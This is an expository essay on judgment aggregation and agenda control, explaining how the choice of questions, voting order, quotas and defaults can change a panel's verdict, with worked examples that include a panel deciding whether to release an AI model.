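# Agenda Control and Procedural Power in Combining the Judgements of Several Evaluators

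## How a procedure can change a verdict when no one changes their mind

Agenda control is the power to change a group's decision by choosing which questions the group answers, or in what order, without changing any member's opinion. Political scientists know it best from legislatures, where the person who decides what comes to a vote, and when, can sometimes determine what passes. The same power exists wherever several people judge one thing and somebody has to combine their answers into a single verdict, as in an appeal court, a promotions committee, or a panel that advises on whether an AI company should release a new model.

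Judgment aggregation studies such cases for yes-or-no judgements. It is a young branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions. An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that judges the matter under review. The designer chooses how to collect and combine the evaluators' judgements, and may also be an evaluator. The profile is the full list of the evaluators' individual judgements. In agenda control, the designer changes the result without persuading anyone, so the profile stays the same.

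### Three evaluators and one model

Suppose a developer asks three evaluators whether it may release a new AI model. Claim p is that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and claim q is that its scores are below the danger level. Claim p matters because a model with a dangerous skill can still score low if the testers prompt it badly. Claim r is that the developer may release the model. All three evaluators agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true, and they disagree only about the facts.

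| | p: full ability drawn out? | q: scores below the danger level? | r: release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each evaluator's answers are consistent, majority voting leads the group to accept p and q but reject the conclusion that follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) attributes this inconsistency to the overlap between majorities. Evaluators 1 and 2 accept p, evaluators 1 and 3 accept q, and only evaluator 1 accepts both.

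This panel has two obvious ways to reach a verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, the evaluators vote on the reasons, p and q, and deduce r from the results. Both reasons pass by two to one, so the developer may release the model. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the evaluators vote on r directly. It fails by two to one, so the developer may not release the model. For this profile, whoever chooses the procedure therefore determines the verdict.

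Such splits occur in few of the possible cases. Each evaluator can answer p and q in four ways, which gives 64 possible profiles for three evaluators. The two procedures disagree on exactly six of them (the one in the table and the five others that assign the same three sets of answers to different evaluators). Kornhauser and Sager (2004) likewise remark in *The Many as One* that the choice of procedure makes no difference in most cases. Six in 64 doesn't predict how often the procedures will disagree in practice, since real evaluators don't answer at random.

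The direction of the split matters more to a designer, and it is the same in all six profiles. Any majority that accepts r also accepts p and q, so a panel that votes on the reasons will never withhold a model that it would have released by voting on r. A designer who wants the model released therefore loses nothing by choosing a vote on the reasons, and one who wants it withheld loses nothing by choosing a vote on r, even if they don't know how the evaluators will answer.

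When a proposal is justified only if three or more claims are all true, majority votes on each claim can approve it even though every evaluator opposes it. List and Pettit imagine three employees, joint owners of their company, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore passes by two to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. This can't happen with only two claims, so a designer who splits the case for a release into more separate findings can make it possible for the release to pass against the judgement of every evaluator.

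List and Pettit point out that a group that wants consistent answers can also let the vote on r stand and overrule the majority on one of the reasons. The model stays in, but the group still has to choose which reason to reject. If it rejects p, the testers have to test harder. If it rejects q, the group has found that the model is too dangerous as it is.

Even an impartial formula can leave the verdict to the designer. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, sets out a rule that selects the consistent set of answers contradicting the fewest individual answers. Applied to the release table, this rule produces a three-way tie, because accepting all three claims, accepting only p, and accepting only q each contradict four of the nine entries. The first option releases the model and the other two withhold it, so the verdict depends on which tie-breaking rule the designer chooses.

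### From a court puzzle to a general problem

The pattern comes from legal scholarship. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, described a criminal appeal in which the defendant claims that his confession was coerced and that the jury selection was improper. Judge A accepts only the first complaint, Judge B accepts only the second, and Judge C accepts neither. If the court votes complaint by complaint, each one fails by two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. (This is the release table again, with "the confession was voluntary" for p, "the jury selection was proper" for q and "the conviction stands" for r.) The result seemed unfair to Kornhauser and Sager, but they also gave the opposing argument, that a court whose judges agree on reasons will find it easier to treat similar cases alike.

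The usual textbook version comes from *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993). A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges divide over contract and breach exactly as the evaluators divide over p and q. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, and it has since arisen in real courts.

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, recounts how the philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the puzzle can arise in an assembly or an expert committee as well as in a court. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, and he shifted the emphasis from the conflict between two voting methods to the contradiction within the group's own answers. List and Pettit then proved that no aggregation rule that keeps a few modest features of majority voting can always avoid this contradiction.

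Kornhauser and Sager had also distinguished votes on preferences from votes on judgements, a distinction on which the whole field rests. When three friends vote on a restaurant, they express what they want, and they can want different things without any of them being wrong. When three racing stewards vote on whether one jockey cut off another, they are trying to establish what is true, so if they disagree, at least one of them is mistaken.

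When a group combines preferences, a conflict between its reasons and its choice is mostly harmless. In Kornhauser and Sager's restaurant case, two of three friends want to eat at the bistro, one for the food and the other because it is around the corner. A vote on the reasons would send them all to the rib house instead, because two of the three choose by quality and two think the ribs are better. Nobody would accept that as grounds for overriding the friend who likes a short walk. The release decision is different because p and q are factual claims, and the panel exists to get them right.

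The profile of judgements doesn't determine which procedure should win in such a case, and the question remains in dispute. Pettit gives priority to the reasons. By Kornhauser and Sager's account, he holds that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to the propositions that support the decision and members have had a fair chance to contest them. Kornhauser and Sager reply that a group in a paradoxical case can put either its reasons or its outcomes in order, but not both, so anyone who gives priority to one must argue for it. Mongin sees merit in both procedures, since a vote on the verdict respects what the judges finally think and a vote on the issues supplies a rationale. He finds no clear-cut solution in the legal literature.

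### What a designer can change

Before a panel can return a verdict, somebody has to choose whether it votes on the reasons or on the bottom line, and has to make other choices as well. A few more definitions help to distinguish them. The agenda is the set of questions or options that the evaluators face. Questions are linked if the answers to some of them constrain the answers to others, as p and q constrain r. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective judgement. The release profile is (J₁, J₂, J₃), where J₁ = {p, q, r}, J₂ = {p, not q, not r} and J₃ = {not p, q, not r}, and a rule F returns a single set F(J₁, J₂, J₃). Majority rule, applied claim by claim, returns {p, q, not r}.

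A quota is the number of evaluators who must accept a claim for the group to accept it. With three evaluators, the quota is two under majority rule and three under unanimity. The default is the verdict that stands if no proposal gains the required support. A procedure consists of a quota, a default, an order for the questions and a division of the evaluators into panels. A verdict is reachable if at least one procedure available to the designer yields it from the given profile.

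Both verdicts are reachable in the release example, and by many routes. In the table below the three evaluators believe the same things throughout.

| Lever | A setting that releases the model | A setting that withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Vote on p and q, deduce r | Vote on r alone |
| Order (earlier answers bind later ones) | p, then q, then r | r first |
| Panels | Evaluator 2 decides p, evaluator 3 decides q | Evaluator 3 decides p, evaluator 2 decides q |
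| Membership (vote on r) | Only evaluator 1 sits | All three sit |
| Thresholds (vote on p and q) | Two votes carry a claim | A claim needs all three votes |
| Defaults (vote on r, any decision needs all three votes) | The model goes out unless the panel blocks it | The model stays in unless the panel clears it |

Evaluators 2 and 3 would each withhold the model. But if the designer gives each of them only the one question they answer yes to, together they release it. This assignment need not arouse suspicion, since specialists normally take the question closest to their specialism.

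Defaults are easy to overlook because they apply only when a vote produces no majority. Kornhauser and Sager describe a case in which Judge A finds for the defendant, Judge B would grant the plaintiff one remedy and Judge C would grant another, so no outcome has a majority. If the default is to find for the defendant when there is no majority, the defendant wins. But if the court first votes on whether the plaintiff should recover anything, Judges B and C form a majority in favor. The choice of remedy then depends on Judge A, even though Judge A thinks the plaintiff should get nothing.

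Dietrich (2013) observes in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* that a collective judgement may depend on which other propositions are under consideration, which gives whoever sets the agenda room to manipulate it. The same problem arises when evaluators give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP itself is €2,900 billion. A designer who prefers the higher figure can ask for GDP directly instead of calculating it from the other two medians.

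The designer in this example can change the verdict only because the evaluators disagree. If all three had accepted both p and q, every setting in the table of levers would release the model. The designer may also be able to reach fewer verdicts if a charter already fixes the question, the quota and the default. Procedure can affect a verdict without bad faith, because someone must choose a procedure before a panel can return a verdict, and that choice can change the result whether or not anyone meant it to.

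Evaluators can also change the verdict through the answers they report, which is easy to confuse with the designer's power to choose the procedure. A sincere voter reports their true judgement, while a strategic voter reports whatever best serves the result they want. Suppose the designer has chosen the premise-based procedure, and evaluator 2, who opposes the release, expects it to lead to release. Evaluator 2 believes p but can vote against it. Then only evaluator 1 accepts p, so the claim fails and the model is not released, even though the procedure hasn't changed. Evaluator 3 can do the same by denying q.

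Such a liar may care about more than the final verdict. In an example from Endriss, a judge wants the group to match her on as many of five claims as possible. Under the premise-based procedure, the group contradicts her on four claims if she answers honestly, but on only three if she lies about one premise. Dietrich and List treat strategic voting as a challenge separate from inconsistency, and *Unpacking the Court* deliberately leaves it out, arguing that sincere judges normally have to be analysed before sophisticated ones. In practice, though, the power to choose the procedure interacts with the power to misreport. In the release example, evaluators 2 and 3 gain nothing by lying when the vote is on r, since they already have the result they want. If a designer switches to a vote on the reasons to get the model released, both have a motive to misreport, and either can block the release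 alone by doing so.

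## Choosing the order in which options are voted on

When a panel chooses among three or more options, there may be no option that a majority ranks first. Committees and parliaments usually handle this by holding a series of two-way votes, and somebody has to decide the order in which the options come up. Evaluators in such a panel rank the options instead of answering yes or no, and one option beats another if a majority ranks it higher.

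Most parliaments use one of two procedures. Under the amendment procedure, the panel votes on the first option against the second, then on the winner against the third, and so on to the end of the list. Under the successive procedure, the panel considers the options one at a time, and either accepts the current option, which ends the voting, or rejects it for good and moves on. If the panel rejects every option but the last, the last one wins. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the United States Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure, while Germany, France, Italy, Spain and many other European countries use the successive one.

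### Four plans and three evaluators

Suppose three evaluators must choose one of four plans for testing a model.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | b | c | d | a |
| Evaluator 2 | a | b | c | d |
| Evaluator 3 | c | d | a | b |

Majorities rank a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a. This is a majority cycle, so whichever plan the panel adopts, a majority would rather have had a different one. (In the two remaining pairs, b beats d and c beats a.)

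A designer who wants plan d can get it under the amendment procedure with the order b, c, a, d. Evaluators 1 and 2 choose b over c, evaluators 2 and 3 then choose a over b, and evaluators 1 and 3 choose d over a. The panel adopts d, although all three evaluators prefer c to d. They never vote between the two, because c loses the first vote and d only comes up in the last.

The minutes wouldn't expose the designer either. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that this kind of voting can't reveal a cycle, since four options make six pairs and three votes settle only three of them. A reader would see that d beat a, a beat b and b beat c, and could easily conclude that d was the strongest plan.

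### What the designer can reach

When evaluators vote sincerely under the amendment procedure, the designer can make any option in the top cycle win, but no other option. The top cycle is the smallest set of options such that every option inside it beats every option outside it. An option outside the set cannot win because the first member to come up beats the current winner, and after that only another member can beat it. The designer can make any member win because a chain of victories runs from that member through all the other options, and listing the chain backwards gives the voting order. For example, plan d beats a, a beats b, and b beats c, so the order c, b, a, d makes d win. All four plans are in the top cycle here, so the designer can make any of them win.

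Evaluators who look ahead are harder to steer. In the order b, c, a, d, they can all see that a would lose the final vote to d, whereas b would win it. A vote between a and b is therefore in effect a choice between d and b. Evaluator 2 likes a best but votes for b, because a vote for a would lead to d, the plan evaluator 2 likes least. Plan c would beat a for the same reason if it had won the first vote, so in the first vote the evaluators can simply choose whichever of b and c they prefer. Plan b wins that vote and the two that follow.

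When evaluators vote strategically under the amendment procedure, no order makes d win. In 1985, the political scientist Jeffrey Banks identified the options that a designer can still make win, now called the Banks set. An option belongs to the set if it heads a list in which each option beats every option below it and no option outside the list beats everything on it. Plan b qualifies with the list b, c, d, because a doesn't beat all three. Plan c qualifies with c, d, a, and plan a with a, b. The longest list that d can head is d, a, but plan c beats both, so d doesn't qualify. To make the head of such a list win, the designer puts the options outside the list first, followed by the list in order. For example, the order a, b, c, d produces b.

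When voting is sincere, an option benefits from being voted on late because it has fewer rivals left to beat. Miller notes that under strategic voting, options voted on early have the advantage.

The successive procedure gives the panel less protection. With the order d, a, b, c, strategic evaluators can see that b would win if only the last two plans remained, and that a majority would accept a to avoid b. Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer d to a, so they accept d in the first vote. Miller shows that strategic voting under the successive procedure always gives the same result as sincere voting under the amendment procedure with the order reversed, so the choice of order can again lead to any plan in the top cycle.

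The table shows how many of the 24 possible orders result in a win for each plan. In the successive procedure, a sincere evaluator accepts an option only if they prefer it to every option not yet voted on.

| Procedure and voting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, sincere | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Amendment, strategic | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Successive, sincere | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Successive, strategic | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

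Under one of the two procedures, strategic voting prevents the designer from getting one plan, which only two orders would have produced without it. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, prove more generally that a designer facing strategic voters can get any outcome under the successive procedure that they can get under the amendment procedure, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Earlier work had concluded that strategic voting greatly reduces a designer's power. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that this work looked only at amendment agendas, although Congress often uses other kinds. When they included every kind that common parliamentary practice allows, the designer's influence grew, even with strategic voters.

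Some arrangements limit the outcomes the designer can bring about. If plan d is the status quo and custom puts the status quo last, as in the amendment procedure of Anglo-American legislatures, sincere voters can end up with b, c or d, and strategic voters always choose b. A knockout tournament, with two opening votes and a final between the winners, can only produce b or c, because the winner has to beat two rivals and a and d each beat only one.

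Strategic voting is also difficult, because evaluators have to know one another's rankings, at least where these affect later votes, and reason backwards from the final vote. Miller doubts that voters can do this when there are many options, so a real panel may well vote sincerely at some stages and strategically at others.

### When the designer can propose anything

A designer with only four options can at most impose the worst of them, but can do much more damage with an unlimited supply. Suppose three evaluators are dividing ten days of computer time, and each wants as many days as possible for its own tests. They vote sincerely on each proposal as it comes.

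| Proposal | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 4 | |
| First proposal | 4 | 4 | 0 | Evaluators 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 5 | 0 | 1 | Evaluators 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | Evaluators 2 and 3 |

Each proposal wins by two to one. After three votes, every evaluator has fewer days than at the start, and seven of the ten days are wasted.

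In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen with policies in general. In his model the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the number of days of testing and the amount of access outside testers get. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it in a straight line. Voters are sincere and consider only the current vote. McKelvey showed that if every point loses to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, including points that everybody dislikes.

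The condition that every point loses to some other point is easy to meet. With three voters on a plane, it fails only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. In 1979, McKelvey extended the result to voters who don't measure policies by straight-line distance, as long as their preferences are continuous, meaning a tiny change in a policy never causes a sudden jump in how they value it. The cycle still covers the whole space, except in special cases with a restrictive kind of symmetry.

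These theorems guarantee that a path exists but put no limit on its length. The designer must be free to propose any point and to keep calling votes until the path ends, and the voters must vote without considering where the proposals are heading. If they do consider this, a designer who fixed the order in advance loses much of this freedom. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) recounts how later work established this limit. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Against strategic voters, a designer with a fixed order can't reach any option that the starting point covers.

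### When the order stops mattering

The power to choose the order depends on there being a cycle. Miller calculates how often a cycle would leave a panel with no option that beats all the others if voters ranked the options at random. With three voters and three options, this happens in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 percent. With a very large number of voters, it happens about 9 percent of the time for three options, about half the time for 11 and about 85 percent of the time for 50.

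Random ranking is close to a worst case, though, and researchers have found very few clear examples of cycles in practice, partly because they rarely have complete rankings to look at. In real voting data, Bredereck and colleagues found that a designer could hardly ever change the winner by changing the order, even though a computer can quickly find a favourable order if one exists.

Cycles also can't arise when the options lie along a single line and every evaluator, comparing two options on the same side of their ideal, prefers the nearer one. Miller credits this result to the economist Duncan Black, who showed that with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner.

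Under the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner is chosen whatever the voting order, because it must come up eventually and no other option can beat it head-to-head. Under the successive procedure, it is also chosen if the evaluators vote strategically, but it can lose if they vote sincerely. An example from Bredereck and colleagues shows how (with release decisions here replacing their lettered options).

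| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | restricted release | full release | withhold |
| Evaluator 2 | full release | restricted release | withhold |
| Evaluator 3 | withhold | restricted release | full release |

Restricted release beats both alternatives by two to one. But suppose the designer uses the successive procedure and puts it first. Only evaluator 1 prefers it to everything still to come, so the panel rejects it, and full release then beats withholding by two to one. A designer who wants a full release can thus get it by offering the compromise too early. A Condorcet winner is guaranteed to win under sincere voting only in one of the last two places, where it has at most one rival left to face. (A strategic evaluator 3 would see this coming and vote for the restricted release straight away.)

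Miller shows that the amendment procedure can defeat a Condorcet winner when evaluators vote sincerely and the panel can adopt several amendments together. Suppose the panel votes on one extra condition for release and then on another. A sincere evaluator whose favourite version contains only the first condition will vote for it, even if they would oppose the two conditions together.

Raising the quota to limit the designer's power can instead increase it. Barberà and Gerber show that simple majority leaves the designer powerless in more profiles than any other quota does. When the designer does have some power, no quota is always best at limiting it. Both examples above illustrate this if the voters are strategic and the later option wins whenever the earlier one falls short of the quota. In the release example, a simple majority always produces the restricted release. If the quota is all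 three votes, whichever option comes last wins, so the designer can get any of the three options. With the four test plans, requiring unanimity under the successive procedure prevents the designer from getting d, because everyone prefers c to d.

A designer who can't choose the order may still choose which options are on the list. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, separates these two kinds of agenda control, which he calls structure and content. If the collective ranking is transitive (whenever it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z), a panel that chooses by that ranking will reach the same result whatever the order of votes. The majority ranking in the release example is transitive, with restricted release first, full release second and withholding last. So the order doesn't matter under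 the amendment procedure, but a designer who leaves restricted release off the list gets a full release. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Deciding on what to Decide*, study bodies in which some members have this power over content, because they decide which issues the whole body will settle and which it will leave open.

Adding an option can change the winner, just as removing one can. Miller gives an example with the Borda rule, which awards points by rank and always produces a transitive collective ranking. Sixty voters prefer L to R and forty prefer R to L, so L wins. Then somebody adds a slightly inferior copy of R, which every voter ranks just below the original. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. L gets 120 points and R gets 140, so R wins, although nobody has changed their mind about L and R.

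The economist Kenneth Arrow required the collective ranking of any two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Vannucci notes that Arrow's main argument for this requirement was that it prevents agenda manipulation. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, any rule that meets the requirement, respects unanimous preferences and always gives a transitive ranking must let one person dictate the result. Vannucci finds a way around this problem if the voters rank every admissible option at the same time as they propose what should be on the list. The problem returns if they settle the list first and rank afterwards.

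### A designer who can respond to each vote

So far the designer has had to fix the order in advance, but committee chairs can often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. Ali and colleagues study such a chair, who makes a known number of proposals, each voted on against the current option. The chair can't commit to later proposals, and the voters are fully strategic.

Their example has the same rankings as the four test plans. Suppose that plan c currently stands, and that the chair ranks the plans d, a, b, c and has three rounds. With strategic evaluators, she could get a at best if she had to fix the order in advance, but she gets d by responding to each vote.

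The reason is easiest to see by working backward from the last round. In that round, the chair proposes the plan she likes best among those that would beat the current one, so she replaces c with b, b with a, or a with d. With two rounds left, a panel that has c will therefore end up with a, and a panel that has b will end up with d. In the first round, the chair proposes b. The evaluators know that accepting it leads to d and rejecting it leads to a. Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer d to a, so they accept. The same two evaluators then help her replace b with a, and a with d.

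All three evaluators prefer c, the plan they started with, to the one they end up with. They would be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal. But evaluators 1 and 2 would break the agreement in the last round, when the chair would propose b, which they prefer to c.

Ali and colleagues consider a finite list of options, with no ties in anyone's ranking and a number of rounds at least equal to the number of options minus one. They prove that the chair then always gets her favourite if and only if the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for every option except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer to it. If a majority had preferred a to d, for instance, the outcome would have stayed at a. Not every finite list meets this condition, but it almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions, and it also holds when the chair can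 attach side payments to a proposal. A chair who faces a simpler decision can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues, even ones already settled in her favour.

The result counts against the idea that clever voters can protect themselves, but it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ranking, including the chair's, and that there is a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which voters can reopen the question indefinitely and the chair has much less power. The chair does better with a moderate number of rounds than with a single round or an endless series, so a chair without a natural deadline has a reason to set one.

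## Choosing and ordering questions that are logically linked

A panel that answers yes-or-no questions can commit itself to a conclusion it never voted on, because its answers to some questions may logically imply answers to others. A designer can exploit this by dropping a question and asking others whose answers imply an answer to it. Designers who have to ask every question can still start with the ones likely to get answers that suit them, so that those answers constrain the answers to later ones.

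### Replacing one question with two

Dietrich imagines the three-member board of a central bank. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. He may believe this, or he may want the bank to raise interest rates, which it will do only if the board sees a risk of inflation. He knows that two members expect no inflation.

| | Will GDP grow? | If GDP grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
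|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The chair replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two other claims, "GDP will grow" and "if GDP grows, prices will rise". Members 1 and 3 vote for the first claim, and members 1 and 2 vote for the second, so both pass. Together the claims imply that prices will rise, so the board is committed to a forecast that two of its three members reject.

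This move would have failed if the board had rejected the growth claim, because its answers would then have left open whether prices would rise. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, shows how a designer can avoid that risk, with the example of a cabinet deciding whether to spend more on education. The bank's chair can do the same by changing his second claim to "prices will rise if and only if GDP grows". Member 2, who expects neither, accepts this, and member 3, who expects growth without inflation, rejects it. Both claims again pass by two to one, but this time any pair of answers would have settled whether prices will rise.

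The chair can also defend the new agenda as a mere rewording of one that asks about growth and inflation separately, since the answers to either pair of questions determine the answers to the other. Yet a board that voted separately on growth and inflation would forecast growth without inflation.

### Three kinds of protection

Dietrich defines three kinds of insensitivity to the agenda, each of which would stop a designer from reversing certain answers by switching agendas. He assumes that the evaluators' judgements don't change with the agenda. Each agenda available to the designer has an aggregation rule, which must return consistent and complete collective answers whenever every evaluator's answers are consistent and complete. The scope of an agenda is the set of all claims that any full set of answers to it must settle. For instance, if the agenda contains p and q, its scope includes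 r (the claim that both are true) and the claim that at least one of them is true.

| Insensitivity | What the designer can't reverse | What it requires | Where it forces a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The answer to a question on both agendas | Independence and coherence | "Strongly connected" agendas |
| Full | Any answer that both agendas settle, even by implication | Independence across the whole scope, and strong coherence | Every agenda with two or more questions, unless the rule is constant |
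| Focal | An answer that both agendas settle and every evaluator shares | Preservation of implicit consensus | Nowhere by itself; combined with basic, every agenda with three or more questions except threshold agendas |

(The results for basic and focal insensitivity also assume that when all the evaluators give identical answers, the panel adopts them.)

Independence means that the panel's answer to each question depends only on the evaluators' answers to that question. Basic insensitivity requires independence. If a rule isn't independent, the panel accepts some claim in one profile and rejects it in another, even though each evaluator gives the same answer on that claim in both. A designer who asks about that claim alone must get the same answer for both profiles, and so reverses one of the two results.

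Coherence requires that when the designer adds questions, the evaluators can answer them in at least one way that leaves the panel's original answers unchanged. This must hold whatever the evaluators themselves answered to the original questions.

Basic insensitivity wouldn't stop the chair of the bank, because his two agendas have no question in common. Majority voting on each question satisfies independence, yet he still manipulates the outcome. Full insensitivity would stop him because it also protects implied answers. It requires independence for every claim in the scope. It also requires strong coherence, which applies whenever the designer enlarges the scope, even if the old questions are no longer asked.

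Focal insensitivity protects only unanimous views. In the safety-guard vote, which lacks it, majorities accept every reason for a sacrifice that all three employees oppose. To guarantee focal insensitivity, the panel must accept any claim that every evaluator's answers imply. This is equivalent to always adopting one evaluator's complete answers, though not always the same evaluator's. Every evaluator's answers imply that at least one of the three evaluators has answered every question correctly, so the panel's answers must imply this too.

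Requiring a panel to give a plan the same rank that every evaluator gives it is asking a lot. Suppose three evaluators rank four plans in the orders a, x, b, c; b, x, c, a; and c, x, a, b. Plan x beats each of the others by two to one, but the panel would have to rank it second because every evaluator does.

### Why the conditions lead to a dictator

Full insensitivity is the easiest case to follow. An agenda with two unconnected questions, p and q, allows four descriptions of the world: both are true, only p is, only q is, or neither is. Each description is in the scope, so whether the panel adopts it can depend only on which evaluators hold it. Dietrich (2006) shows that if every evaluator holds the same description, the panel must adopt it, unless the rule is constant, meaning that it returns the same answers whatever the evaluators think.

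Let A, B and C be three of the descriptions, and suppose three evaluators all hold A. Evaluator 1 switches to B. If the panel still adopts A, evaluator 1 then switches to C. The panel still adopts A after this second switch, because the same people hold A as before. Evaluators 2 and 3 then do the same in turn. At some point a switch to B must make the panel drop A, because otherwise it would adopt A when everyone holds C.

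Suppose this happens with evaluator 2. Evaluator 1 now holds C, evaluator 2 holds B and evaluator 3 holds A. The panel can't adopt C, because it rejected C when C had the same supporter. It can't adopt the fourth description either, because that still has no supporters. It must adopt B, which only evaluator 2 holds. Dietrich then proves that the panel adopts B whenever evaluator 2 holds it, whatever the others answer, and that the same is true of every other description.

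The argument against basic insensitivity takes more steps. Under independence, whether a claim passes depends only on which evaluators support it. In the release example, suppose everyone accepts q. Then p and r have the same supporters, and the panel must give them the same answer. So any group that can carry p can also carry r, and vice versa. The same reasoning applies to q and r, so the same groups can carry all three claims. In the original profile, evaluators 1 and 2 accept p, and evaluators 1 and 3 accept q. If both pairs can carry a claim, the panel must accept r, which only evaluator 1 supports. Evaluator 1 can then carry any of the three claims alone.

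On a strongly connected agenda, this kind of argument always shows that one evaluator is a dictator. Such an agenda has chains of implications from every claim to every other, with the help of further claims on it, and meets a technical condition that most agendas meet. The standard example is a ranking of three or more options, for which the result is Arrow's theorem. The release agenda isn't strongly connected, because denying one of its claims never helps to establish another. It therefore allows a rule that accepts a claim only when the whole panel does, so that agreement between two evaluators is never enough.

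### Questions on a single scale

Majority voting does much better on a threshold agenda, where each claim is weaker than the one before. Suppose three evaluators estimate the risk of a serious accident at 0.5, 3 and 8 percent.

| | Below 1%? | Below 5%? | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 3 | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

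The majority's answers can't contradict one another here, because anyone who accepts a stronger claim also accepts all the weaker ones. With an odd number of evaluators, the majority's answers match those of the evaluator in the middle. Majority voting therefore satisfies independence and preserves implicit consensus, because the panel adopts one evaluator's complete answers. The designer can add "below 2%" or drop "below 10%" without changing any other answer. Dietrich suggests that a hiring committee could face such an agenda when judging whether a candidate would publish fewer than a given number of papers a year.

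The designer keeps some power even with threshold questions. The panel's answers imply that the risk is between 1 and 5 percent, but if the designer asks that directly, only evaluator 2 says yes. Full insensitivity therefore fails on threshold agendas too. Whoever decides which threshold is low enough for release also has a great deal of influence, and no rule for voting on the thresholds can remove it.

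*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that, even if the questions don't form a scale, majority voting stays consistent when the evaluators can be lined up so that, for every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. A panel that ranges from the most cautious member to the least cautious may meet this condition. The release panel doesn't, because p and q require evaluator 1 to stand between the other two, and evaluator 1 is the only one who accepts r, so those who reject r would be on both sides.

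### Letting earlier answers bind later ones

A panel whose majority judgements contradict one another can avoid inconsistency by deciding the questions one at a time. Under sequential majority voting, it follows the majority on each question unless its earlier answers already imply an answer, which it then accepts. List argues that this suits bodies that follow precedent, or that would lose credibility or money by reversing a decision.

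In the release example, majorities accept p and q and reject r. The table shows what happens under each of the six possible orders.

| Order | First answer | Second answer | Implied answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | p: yes | q: yes | r: yes | release |
| q, p, r | q: yes | p: yes | r: yes | release |
| p, r, q | p: yes | r: no | q: no | withhold |
| r, p, q | r: no | p: yes | q: no | withhold |
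| q, r, p | q: yes | r: no | p: no | withhold |
| r, q, p | r: no | q: yes | p: no | withhold |

In every row, the panel overrules its majority on the question it takes last. A designer who wants the model released therefore only has to put r last. A designer who wants it withheld can also choose the official explanation. If q comes last, the panel finds that the scores are too high, and if p comes last, it finds that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. In both cases, two of the three evaluators disagree with the finding.

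A panel that infers its findings from its verdict is reasoning backwards, sometimes with alarming results. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, describe a government whose members must judge three propositions: that a country has weapons of mass destruction, that action against it is right, and that action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. Most members reject the first, and most accept each of the others. If the government first decides whether the weapons exist, it concludes that it shouldn't act, but if it first decides whether to act, it chooses action and then infers that the weapons exist.

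The order of the questions can even defeat a unanimous view. In an example from List, each of three ministers wants to increase two of the budgets for education, health and defence, and each leaves out a different one. They all oppose higher taxes, and all agree that increasing all three budgets would require them. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, increase spending on education and health, and then have to refuse an increase for defence. If they vote on taxes last, all three increases pass by two to one and the government has to raise taxes.

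List calls this path-dependence and proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a claim exactly when one consistent part of the panel's majority answers implies the claim and another consistent part implies its denial. For r, the majority accepts p and q, which together imply r, but also rejects r. The same theorem covers a single person with inconsistent inclinations, but a person can avoid path-dependence by becoming consistent. All three ministers are already consistent, so a group can't rely on that remedy.

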